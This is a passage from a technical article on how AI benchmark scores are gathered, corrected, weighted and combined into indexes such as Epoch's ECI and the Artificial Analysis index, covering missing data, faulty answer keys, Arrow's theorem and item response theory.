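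CAISI thinks its budget, scaffold and system prompt explain why its SWE-bench Verified scores are lower than other evaluators'. The difference matters little if every score comes from CAISI, but mixing sources can reverse a comparison. Comparing DeepSeek's own score for V4 Pro with CAISI's score for Opus 4.6 would put V4 Pro slightly ahead, whereas CAISI's scores for both models put it five points behind.

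Smaller details can matter too:

- **The prompt.** CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for its mathematics benchmarks and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. It doesn't specify whether this was true of every model or only of GLM-5.2. On each of the three benchmarks, the five models in its table are less than four points apart, so giving the prompt to only some of them could have changed the order.
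- **The answer format.** Epoch gives no credit on GPQA Diamond if a model doesn't present its answer in the required form. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% as a result, although random guessing among the four options would get about 25%.
- **The number of tasks.** gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) warns readers to check whether a score covers 484 or 500 tasks. CAISI uses 489. A model that solves 400 tasks would score 82.6% out of 484 but 80% out of 500.
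- **The computer.** Anthropic ran the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different allocations of computing resources. With a strict limit, a brief spike in memory use can shut down a task that the model would otherwise have completed.

### Who ran the tests

The simplest way to keep conditions the same is for one organisation to run all the evaluations, as Artificial Analysis does for its index. Even then, models may not all see the same material. In some of its evaluations, Artificial Analysis gives images to models that can accept them, and text-only models have to answer without them.

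Epoch can't afford to run every benchmark it wants. Of the 59 in the ECI, it runs 13 itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that outside sources generally don't use the same scaffold for every model, even within one benchmark. The ECI covers far more benchmarks than Epoch could run alone, but the scores it draws on are less comparable.

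Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch suspects that different settings caused the gap, but it couldn't identify which ones because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. The gap grows when Epoch rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so 65% becomes 53% and 55% becomes 40%. Epoch uses its own runs for this benchmark, so Anthropic's figure doesn't enter the index.

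A difference this large seems to be unusual. When Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA scores with its own measurements, most matched closely. This is reassuring about developers' honesty, but GPQA is a multiple-choice test that needs very little software. The results are weaker evidence about long coding tasks, where two honest testers can easily get different scores.

### What to do with empty cells

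Aggregation can sometimes work even when most scores are missing, because different models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks, but each model still needs enough informative scores. Ho and colleagues required each model to have results on at least four benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, most estimates hardly changed, but more models received implausibly high or low values.

Epoch AI's current rule is stricter. At least four of a model's scores must lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling, because scores near the extremes provide little information about capability. On the curve Epoch fitted to ARC-AGI, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%, and about 14 more to go from 98% to 99.9%. A few badly written questions could hide the difference between 98% and 99.9%. Epoch also keeps the extreme scores of models that qualify, but a model with ten results,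 most of them near 0% or 100%, might get no published value.

Having four good scores doesn't help if they are the wrong four. Imagine three models and four equally difficult benchmarks:

| | W | X | Y | Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose models A and B both average 60 across the same benchmarks, but A's scores on benchmarks Y and Z are missing because its developer published only the two best results. A's available scores average 70, so A appears to be ten points better than B.

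Estimating benchmark difficulty doesn't solve this problem. It would help if W and X were easier than Y and Z, because B and C would also score higher on them. But B and C do equally well on all four, so the method estimates the same difficulty for each and doesn't discount A's scores of 70. Adding hundreds of other models to the table wouldn't remove the need to test A on Y and Z.

The result would be different if chance had decided which two of A's scores were available. Of the six possible pairs, one averages 70, one averages 50 and the other four average 60, so the estimates are right on average even though some are wrong. Statisticians call this kind of gap missing at random, and it makes an aggregate less precise without biasing it.

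Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose flattering results, but says its own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce the problem because they report scores whether they are good or bad. Nearly all of the 14 benchmarks for which it relies on developers date from 2022 or earlier, so selective reporting probably affects the values of older models most. But independent testers also leave gaps related to capability, because they tend to run new, difficult benchmarks on the best models and stop running old ones. In the four-axis reconstruction, eight older question-answering benchmarks have no results for any model released after mid-2024. Humans appear to beat AI on the skill these benchmarks define, but nobody has tested the current best models on it.

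The reconstruction compensates for sparse data partly by assuming that each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, is likely to be better than the last. The scores can override this assumption, but the estimate for a model with few scores will stay close to it. This is a reasonable way to estimate one model's capability but a poor way to test whether progress has slowed, because the method already treats improvement as likely. The ECI makes no assumptions about release dates or developers, so it avoids this problem but has less information to use when a model has few scores.

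Evaluators can also estimate a missing score, which statisticians call imputation. For example, CAISI used item response theory to estimate V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a subset of the challenges. This generally works by using other models' results to estimate how difficult each challenge is, estimating the new model's ability from the challenges it attempted, and then predicting how often it would succeed on the rest.

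The estimate assumes that the same challenges are hard for V4 Pro as for other models. If V4 Pro is unusually bad at some type of challenge that was missing from the subset, 32% is too high. CAISI marks the figure as imputed but gives no margin of error, while GLM-5.2's measured score on the same benchmark is 39.3%, plus or minus 2.9. Imputation also adds no new information about V4 Pro. CAISI had no ExploitBench result to report for V4 Pro and left that cell empty.

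### When the benchmark itself is wrong

A fully tested model can still get a misleading score if a benchmark's questions or reference answers contain mistakes. FrontierMath's problems are set at the level of expert mathematicians and are very hard to check. Epoch puts the error rate of the original version at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch's audit raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar. Ho and colleagues also cite reviews of SWE-bench Verified and the computer-use benchmark OSWorld as evidence that some benchmarks have high error rates.

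A wrong answer key lowers the highest score that a model can get by answering correctly. If a share e of the questions have wrong keys, and no model gives the wrong answer that the key expects, then

$$\text{measured score} = (1 - e) \times \text{true score}$$

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong for 40% of its questions, a model that can solve 80% of the questions scores 48%, and one that can solve 99% scores 59.4%. The benchmark then appears far from saturated, even though the second model can solve almost every question.

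This also makes the benchmark look too difficult. A benchmark's ECI difficulty is the capability at which a model is expected to score 50%. With 40% of the keys wrong, a model has to solve 83% of the problems to reach that score. The 50% mark would move up by about 8 ECI points if the benchmark's true curve were as steep as ARC-AGI's, and by about 20 if it were as gradual as that of WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. The fitted curve would probably also be too flat, because the best models' scores would bunch together just below 60%.

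Epoch corrects for known errors by rescaling scores so that the highest possible score is 100%. A score of 50% on the original FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 becomes about 88%. This correction is accurate if models can never get credit for a faulty problem. But if correct answers still earned credit on half of the faulty problems, the maximum would be 78.5% and the corrected score should be 64%. Using the repaired problems avoids having to guess how many faulty problems can still earn credit, and Epoch ignores a model's score on the old version whenever it has one on the new version.

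Errors that affect all models equally shrink the gaps between their scores but don't change their order. This fits the result of the FrontierMath audit. The order can change if the errors affect some models more than others. Suppose 40 out of 100 answers in the key are wrong, and two models can solve 90% and 80% of the problems. They should score 54 and 48. But if the weaker model has seen the key in training and reproduces ten of the wrong answers, it scores 58 and ranks first. Stanford (2025) warns that flawed benchmarks can promote weaker models in this way and penalise better ones.

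Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers look for suspicious patterns in the results. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six models by their overall performance on a benchmark and had each answer every question 20 times. Better models should usually succeed more often on a sound question, so the method flags questions where they do worse than weaker models by more than chance would explain.

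Across three groups of models, the method flagged 48–58% of the questions in GPQA, but only 4–8% of those in the mathematics benchmark MATH. The threshold allows up to 5% of sound questions to be flagged by chance, so the MATH figure is close to what one would expect from a benchmark with few flawed questions. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the method flagged 4% with one group of models and 28% with another.

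A flag is a reason to inspect a question, and Hu and colleagues are clear that it doesn't prove the question is faulty. They did find faults when they examined some of the flagged questions. But a difficult multiple-choice question can produce the same pattern without being faulty. A weak model that guesses will be right about a quarter of the time, while a slightly better one may consistently choose a tempting wrong answer. So it would be a mistake to treat the GPQA figure as an error rate and rescale the scores as Epoch did for FrontierMath.

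## Averaging, weighting and ranking

Once a publisher has a table of comparable scores, the simplest way to get one number per model is to average each row. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, describe this as the prevailing approach in benchmarking. Every average of this kind has the form

$$\text{index} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

where each s is the model's score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. The weights add up to 1, and in a plain mean they are all equal. They work as exchange rates between skills. If coding has a weight of 15% and document reading 5%, a model can lose three points on document reading for every point it gains on coding and keep the same index value.

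### Plain and rescaled averages

A benchmark's influence on the ranking depends on both its weight and how far apart the models' scores are. CritPt, a set of physics research problems, joined the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026. GPT-5.2 then had the best score, 11.6%, and several models solved none of the problems, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. At CritPt's current weight of 10%, scores between 0% and 11.6% can separate two models by at most 1.2 index points. The gap could reach six points on a benchmark with the same weight and scores between 20% and 80%.

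A publisher can even this out by rescaling each benchmark before averaging, so that the lowest score in the table becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100. But the comparison between two models then depends on which other models are in the table. Suppose scores range from 85 to 95 on an easy benchmark and from 10 to 60 on a hard one. Model P scores 95 on the easy benchmark and 30 on the hard one, and model Q scores 87 and 40. After rescaling, P averages 70 and Q averages 40. If the publisher then adds a very weak model that scores 35 and 10, Q's average rises to about 73 while P's stays at 70, so Q ranks above P.

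| Method | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| Mean after rescaling | 70.0 | 40.0 |
| Mean after rescaling, with the weak model included | 70.0 | 73.3 |

Q's 87 was near the bottom of the range until the weak model's score extended the range downward. Measuring each score in standard deviations from the average has the same drawback, because adding a model also changes the average and the standard deviation.

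Fixed end points avoid this. Artificial Analysis uses them for AA-Briefcase, which consists of 91 tasks from simulated office projects. The company combines pass/fail checks with AI judges' comparisons of pairs of submissions to produce an Elo rating, the kind of rating that chess players have. It then converts the rating into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}$$

Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 1 count as 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a fixed rating of 1,000, which converts to a score of 25%. Since AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, the same lead would add 1.5 points at the same published weight. Adding new models can also change existing Elo ratings, so the company freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds that model.

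How a benchmark credits partial success can also affect its results. On AutomationBench-AA, where models carry out workflows across business software, Artificial Analysis gives credit for each completed objective unless the model breaks a safety condition. GPT-6 Astra scores 68.5% under this rule, just ahead of Grok 4.6 at 66.7%. If only fully completed workflows counted, Astra would score 41.6%, and the nearest rival that Artificial Analysis names would be Claude Fable 5.1, at 32.1%.

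### Counting a skill twice

Listing one benchmark as two similar ones gives it more weight in a plain mean, which can reverse a close ranking. Suppose model X scores 80 in coding and 50 in mathematics, and model Y scores 60 and 68. X leads by 65 to 64 on a plain mean. X is 20 points ahead in coding and Y is 18 points ahead in mathematics, so Y leads overall when mathematics has more than 20/38 of the weight, or about 53%. Adding a second mathematics benchmark with the same scores raises that weight from half to two-thirds and puts Y ahead by 65.3 to 60.

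A more sophisticated method doesn't necessarily solve this, and Ho and colleagues concede that the ECI's has the same weakness.

Fixed category weights partly solve this problem. If mathematics has half the total weight, two mathematics benchmarks split that half, and X stays ahead. Someone still has to choose the categories and assign tests to them, and the revisions of the Artificial Analysis index show how much these choices can affect the results.

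### The weights of the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October 2026. The company released the current version, 5.0.1, in November after regrading CritPt, and kept the same weights. The table compares version 5 with version 4.3, from September.

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight in v4.3 | Weight in v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Tasks from long office projects | 15% | 15% |
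| GDPval-AA | Practical tasks from many professions | 10% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 10% | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through a command line | 10% | 10% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research through a command line | – | 15% |
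| CritPt | Physics research problems | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not making things up | 15% | 15% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning about long texts | 5% | – |

Tests carried over unchanged make up 35% of the weight in version 5 of the index. Revised editions of CritPt, Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience make up another 35%, and two new tests, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, make up the remaining 30%.

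The company changed the published category weights to 25% each, from 30% each for agents and general and 20% each for coding and scientific reasoning. It also moved tests between categories. GDP.pdf went from general to knowledge work, the new name for agents, and Humanity's Last Exam went from scientific reasoning to general. Because of these moves, the changes in weight are different when the old tests are sorted into the new categories.

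| Category | v4.3 as published | v4.3 in v5's categories (arithmetic) | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work (formerly agents) | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Coding | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Science | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| General | 30% | 30% | 25% |

On this comparison, science gained two and a half times its earlier weight, while knowledge work lost more than a third.

Changing the weights alone can shift a model's index value by nearly five points. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who keeps an online gallery of language models, lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. With 25% for each category, the index value is 26. With the weights in the middle column, it would be almost 31. Equal weights also rest on a judgement, namely that science should count as much as all office work.

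The weight of tests in which a model works through a task over many steps rose from 40% to 60%, because the new coding and science tests are of this kind. This change is also not apparent from the category names, since the "agents" category no longer exists.

Two of those tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, appear to measure different things, although both require work through a command line. Together they have a quarter of the weight, so if they measured the same skill, it would be counted twice, in different categories. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67% but scores 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra scores 63%.

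### How revisions change the scores

A model's value can differ greatly between versions of the index. Blank cells mean only that the comparison below doesn't use a figure for that version.

| Model | v4.0 | v4.1 | v4.3 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | 50 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 61 | 51 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 59 | 47 | |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | | |
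| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 54 | | 26 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 53 | 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | | | at least 42 | 32 |

Claude Fable 5 ranked first in June with 64.9 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Its score had fallen to 50 by September, although the model hadn't become worse. The company behind the benchmark had replaced easier tests with harder ones, which lowers scores for all models. The top score had also dropped in January, from 73 to 50, when version 4.0 replaced version 3, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*.

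A series of published scores is therefore easy to misread. In mid-November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65. Someone who remembered Fable 5's 64.9 from June might conclude that Anthropic had made no progress in five months, although the two scores come from very different suites. Raschka warns about this and stores scores from different versions separately.

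If every score fell by the same amount, the ranking would survive. But revisions affect some models much more than others:

- In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Kimi K2.6 two points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. After the change to version 4.1 in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put V4 Pro one point ahead.
- MiMo V2.5 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, was about 11 points behind Claude Fable 5 on version 4.0 and 24 points behind on version 4.3, assuming that both MiMo figures are for the same setting.
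- Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on version 4.3. On version 5, Astra has 57 and Fable 5.1 isn't among the top three, so it has at most 55.

The change to version 5 also widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed model, from three points on version 4.3 to 12. The 12-point gap is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 points and was classed as open-weight although Moonshot hadn't yet released its weights. The best model that anyone could download scored 32 points, which was 26 behind Claude Opus 5.5.

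Even without new tests, small changes can affect rankings when scores are close. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of its tests and updated a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. In July, the top three models had been only two points apart.

### Why the company keeps changing it

Artificial Analysis says it revises its index mainly because some tests are saturated, newer ones are closer to real work, and private questions are harder to game. For version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers, from 20% to 40%, then raised it to 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5. The company had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, but decided that progress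 was too fast to wait for version 5.

These are sensible reasons, but the revisions make it hard to work out why a particular gap grew. IT之家 attributes the wider gap between open and closed models partly to the private questions, which stop developers from gaining points by training for public tests. But the two tests where it finds the gap most obvious, HLE-Diamond (the revised Humanity's Last Exam) and Terminal-Bench-Science, are both outside the private 60%. K3.1 Pro scores 29 percentage points below Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, which accounts for 4.4 of the 11 index points between them. On HLE-Diamond, it scores 31 percentage points below Opus 5.5, which accounts for 3.1 of the 12 index points between those two.

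On FrontierCode, which is private, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. Training for public tests may still explain part of the gap, since developers have had little time to prepare for a new test, even a public one. But the harder science tasks and their larger weight seem at least as important.

Version 5 also widened the gaps between different effort settings of the same model. The range grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and doubled to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest settings, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. This puts its lowest setting at about 35 points, well below K3.1 Pro's 46.

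A publisher can keep comparisons fair within each version by rerunning every model, but this takes time and money. A few days after version 5 came out, only 15 of the 87 models in Raschka's gallery that had a page at Artificial Analysis had a version 5 score. For long-term trends, Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, which it describes as an estimate based on item response theory.

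Other aggregates can disagree even about models tested at the same time. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59. The ECI ranked the three in the opposite order, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The gaps are too small to give much confidence in either order.

### Ranking by the share of rivals beaten

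Averaging scores assumes that a point gained on one benchmark can make up for a point lost on another. An evaluator who doubts this can use only the models' ranks on each benchmark. The most common such method is the mean win rate, which is the share of rival models that a model beats on each benchmark, averaged across benchmarks. It gives the same ranking as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

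Win rates don't require a common unit, and one extreme score can't dominate the result. But they don't reflect the size of each win, so beating another model by 0.1 points counts as much as beating it by 40. They also make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose A beats B in coding and writing, and B beats A in mathematics, so A has the higher win rate. Then C and D join. Both lose to A and B in coding and writing, but in mathematics they beat A and lose to B. B now has the higher win rate, with seven wins in nine comparisons to A's six.

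| | With A and B only | After C and D join |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Writing | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Mathematics | B, A | B, C, D, A |
| A's mean win rate | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| B's mean win rate | 33.3% | 77.8% |

B overtakes A even though neither model's scores have changed and A still beats B on two of the three benchmarks. A developer could exploit this by releasing several mediocre models that beat a competitor on its weakest benchmark.

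Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect in real data from HELM, an evaluation project that began at Stanford. HELM records how accurate language models are on each of MMLU's 57 subjects, how long they take and how much text they produce. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus placed third of 15 models when its ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity were averaged. When the researchers added Llama 2, Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered only Claude 3 Opus's speed rank of the two. The researchers found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

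Majority voting avoids this problem by comparing two models at a time. A ranks above B if it does better on more of the measures, and no other model affects the comparison. However, the results can go round in a circle. On formal logic, the three measures rank the models as follows:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
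| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Whichever model the evaluator ranks first, another model beats it on two of the three measures. When Gordienko and colleagues searched different sets of three measures, they found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

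In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. In his theorem, voters rank candidates and a rule combines their rankings into one. Here the benchmarks are the voters and the AI models are the candidates. Arrow asked for a rule that meets five conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
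- If every benchmark ranks A above B, the combined ranking does too.
- The combined order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders A and B, and not on where other models stand.
- No single benchmark decides every comparison by itself.

With at least two benchmarks and three models, no rule meets all five conditions. The mean win rate fails the condition that the ranking of two models must not depend on other models, and majority voting can produce cycles. Ranking the models by one benchmark alone meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth, because it makes that benchmark a dictator.

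The theorem doesn't rule out a weighted average of scores, because it covers only rules that use rankings, and an average also uses the size of each difference. With fixed weights and scales, the order of A and B depends only on their own scores, so C and D could not have put B ahead. But the publisher has to decide how many coding points a mathematics point is worth, and the scores don't determine the answer.

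Majority voting works if all the benchmarks rank the models in the same order, so Arrow's theorem does not mean that every set of benchmarks leads to a contradiction.

Gordienko and colleagues cite Zhang and Hardt (2024), who used Arrow's theorem to analyse multi-task benchmarks and emphasised a trade-off between diversity and stability. A suite is diverse if its benchmarks rank the models differently, and stable if adding or removing a model doesn't change the combined order of the others. In the example of A, B, C and D, the reversal was possible only because mathematics ranked the models differently from coding and writing. If A had also beaten B in mathematics, it would have beaten B and every model that B beat on each benchmark, so no newcomer could have put B ahead on mean win rate. But a mathematics test that always gave the same order as the other two would have added little to the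 ranking.

Weighted averages have a similar tension, which comes from the choice of weights instead of the rivals. A model that wins on every benchmark comes first under any weights, but no model does this on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on FrontierCode, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience; GPT-6 Astra leads on Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt; and Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Each of them would therefore come first under some set of weights.

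Most such weights would be absurd, but the top two models are only one point apart. The company could put Astra first by moving five percentage points of weight from a test that Opus 5.5 wins to one that Astra wins, if the two winning margins added up to more than 20 points.

### When the impossibility can be avoided

Arrow required a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings, but real results follow patterns. Gordienko and colleagues therefore looked for patterns under which majority voting is guaranteed to produce a ranking without cycles and meet Arrow's other conditions.

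The best-known pattern is single-peakedness. The models can be arranged in a line, perhaps from smallest to largest, so that each measure has a best point on the line and models do worse on it the further they are from that point in either direction. Accuracy might be best at the large end and speed at the small end. Among any three models, the one in the middle then never comes last on any measure. A cycle like the one in formal logic can't occur, because it requires each of the three models to come last on some measure. The guarantee requires an odd number of measures, because an even number can produce ties.

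On MMLU's questions about human ageing, for example, a later version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an earlier version of GPT-4 gave the briefest answers. The three rankings were single-peaked with the earlier GPT-4 in the middle, and it beat each of the other models on two of the three measures.

Two other patterns work. In one, any group of models can be split into two parts so that each measure ranks one part entirely above the other, though the higher part may differ between measures. In the other, any two measures rank at most one pair of models differently.

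Gordienko and colleagues tested how often real data fit the three patterns, using 3,486 combinations of models and measures from HELM. At least one pattern held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations, and single-peakedness alone held for 40.9%. Much of this fit came from measures that were nearly the same. HELM has four accuracy measures that differ only in how strictly they treat the form of an answer. When a combination contained only these, single-peakedness held in 99% of cases, compared with 33.1% when it included speed or brevity.

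Majority voting often works even without these patterns. It gave a ranking without cycles in about 81% of cases when the measures were one accuracy measure, speed and brevity. In a separate collection of 80 datasets from OpenML, a platform for machine-learning experiments, only four had one of the patterns, but 40 gave a proper ranking. In another 21, one model beat every other, though there were cycles among the other models.

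These percentages do not apply directly to an index of AI capabilities. Most of the measures in the HELM analysis concern one test at a time, and faster models are often less accurate. Benchmarks of different skills tend to agree more than speed and accuracy do, which should make cycles rarer. On the other hand, 60 of the 83 groups of models were random selections of three to five, while a leaderboard may have hundreds. Gordienko and colleagues found that the patterns were less common in larger groups.

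They advise checking for cycles before publishing a ranking. If there are any, the evaluator can check whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, the evaluator can publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This worked for 18 of the remaining 19 OpenML datasets.

An evaluator can also leave some models unranked relative to each other. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) rank one algorithm for training neural networks above another on a problem only if it is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the rest. Under this rule, neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6 Astra would rank above the other on the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index. This result is less convenient for a buyer than a clear winner, but it does not depend on how the tests are weighted.

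## Estimating a latent capability with item response theory

The ECI and CAISI's estimates are based on the idea that passing a hard test is better evidence of capability than passing an easy one. But nobody knows in advance how hard a test is for AI models, and the share of models that fail it isn't enough to determine this. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that it also matters how capable those models are. If half of a group of strong models fail one test and half of a group of weak models fail another, the first test is harder. Estimating difficulty therefore requires knowing the models' capability, and vice versa, so item response theory (IRT) estimates the two together.

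### CAISI's model of single tasks

CAISI uses the simplest version of IRT, the one-parameter or Rasch model:

$$p = \sigma(\theta - \delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the model's capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if two units above, and 27% if one unit below.

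The equation is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{p}{1 - p} = e^{\theta - \delta}$$

One more unit of capability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every task. In its later report on GLM-5.2, CAISI states that 400 points on its scale correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds, as in chess ratings. A 200-point increase therefore multiplies the odds by about 3.2, which agrees with the tripling in the V4 Pro report.

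GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving any task should be about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time.

The difference in benchmark averages can be much smaller. On ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, only a 4.4-fold difference in odds. GPT-5.5's lead may be smaller on abstract puzzles than elsewhere. But the ratio would also shrink if the benchmark mixed easy and hard tasks, because both models would solve most of the easiest tasks and fail most of the hardest.

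### Why CAISI's weights still matter

To fit the model, a computer looks for the capabilities and difficulties that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Let y be 1 for each task a model solves and 0 for each task it fails, and let w be the task's weight. The fit maximises the weighted log-likelihood:

$$\sum_j w_j \left[ y_j \ln p_j + (1 - y_j) \ln (1 - p_j) \right]$$

When θ rises slightly, each term changes at the rate w(y − p). These changes must cancel out at the maximum, so

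$$\sum_j w_j y_j = \sum_j w_j p_j(\theta)$$

The left side is the model's weighted total score. The right side is the total that a model with capability θ would get on average, and it rises with θ. If every model has attempted every task, the right side is the same function of θ for all of them, so a model with a higher weighted total always gets a higher θ. The fit determines the distances between models but can't change this order. Truong and Koyejo prove the unweighted version of this result, in which the number of correct answers contains all the information that the answers hold about capability.

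So when every model has attempted every task, a model gets no extra credit for solving hard ones. Suppose a test has an easy task with a difficulty of −1 and a hard task with a difficulty of 1. A model that solves only the hard task gets θ = 0, and so does a model that solves only the easy one. Solving the hard task is more impressive, but failing the easy task counts against the model by the same amount. Difficulty affects the ranking only when models have attempted different tasks.

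CAISI weights the five domains equally, and weights the benchmarks within each domain equally. If its fit used only the nine benchmarks in the V4 Pro report, SWE-bench Verified would have a tenth of the total weight, spread over 489 tasks, and the mathematics benchmark OTIS-AIME would have a fifteenth, spread over 30 questions. One mathematics question would then count about 11 times as much as one software task. The real ratio is probably somewhat different because CAISI's fit also includes older benchmarks. This weighting is a judgment call, but there is a good reason for it, since without any weights the domain with the most tasks would dominate.

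The derivation agrees with CAISI's results. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro have domain-weighted averages of 83.1%, 70.7% and 63.1% on the nine benchmarks, and their IRT estimates of 1,260, 999 and 800 are in the same order. The two orders could have differed, because the fit used 16 benchmarks and some models hadn't been run on all of them.

The weights can also change between reports. The benchmarks listed in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment don't include ARC-AGI-2 or any other test of abstract reasoning. If CAISI still weighted the domains equally, the weight of each of the four remaining domains rose from a fifth to a quarter. CAISI also fitted a separate model to the cyber benchmarks alone. GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 on the overall scale and to the newer Opus 4.6 on the cyber scale.

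Some benchmarks give fractional scores rather than a pass or fail. PortBench, for example, records the percentage of hidden tests that the rewritten program passes. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to fit one curve to both kinds of score without specifying how the fractional scores scatter around it. The result about total scores would still hold in the one-parameter case, because the equation works the same way when y is a fraction.

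### Epoch's model of benchmark averages

Epoch AI fits its model to whole-benchmark scores:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma(\alpha (C - D))$$

C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI value, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, α, measures how sharply the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty.

Ho and colleagues explain that benchmarks need different slopes because some contain a wider range of tasks than others. Under the one-parameter model, if every task in a benchmark had the same difficulty, an AI model with capability one unit above that difficulty would score 73%. If half the tasks were two units easier and half were two units harder, the same AI model would score only 61%. The second benchmark therefore has a shallower slope.

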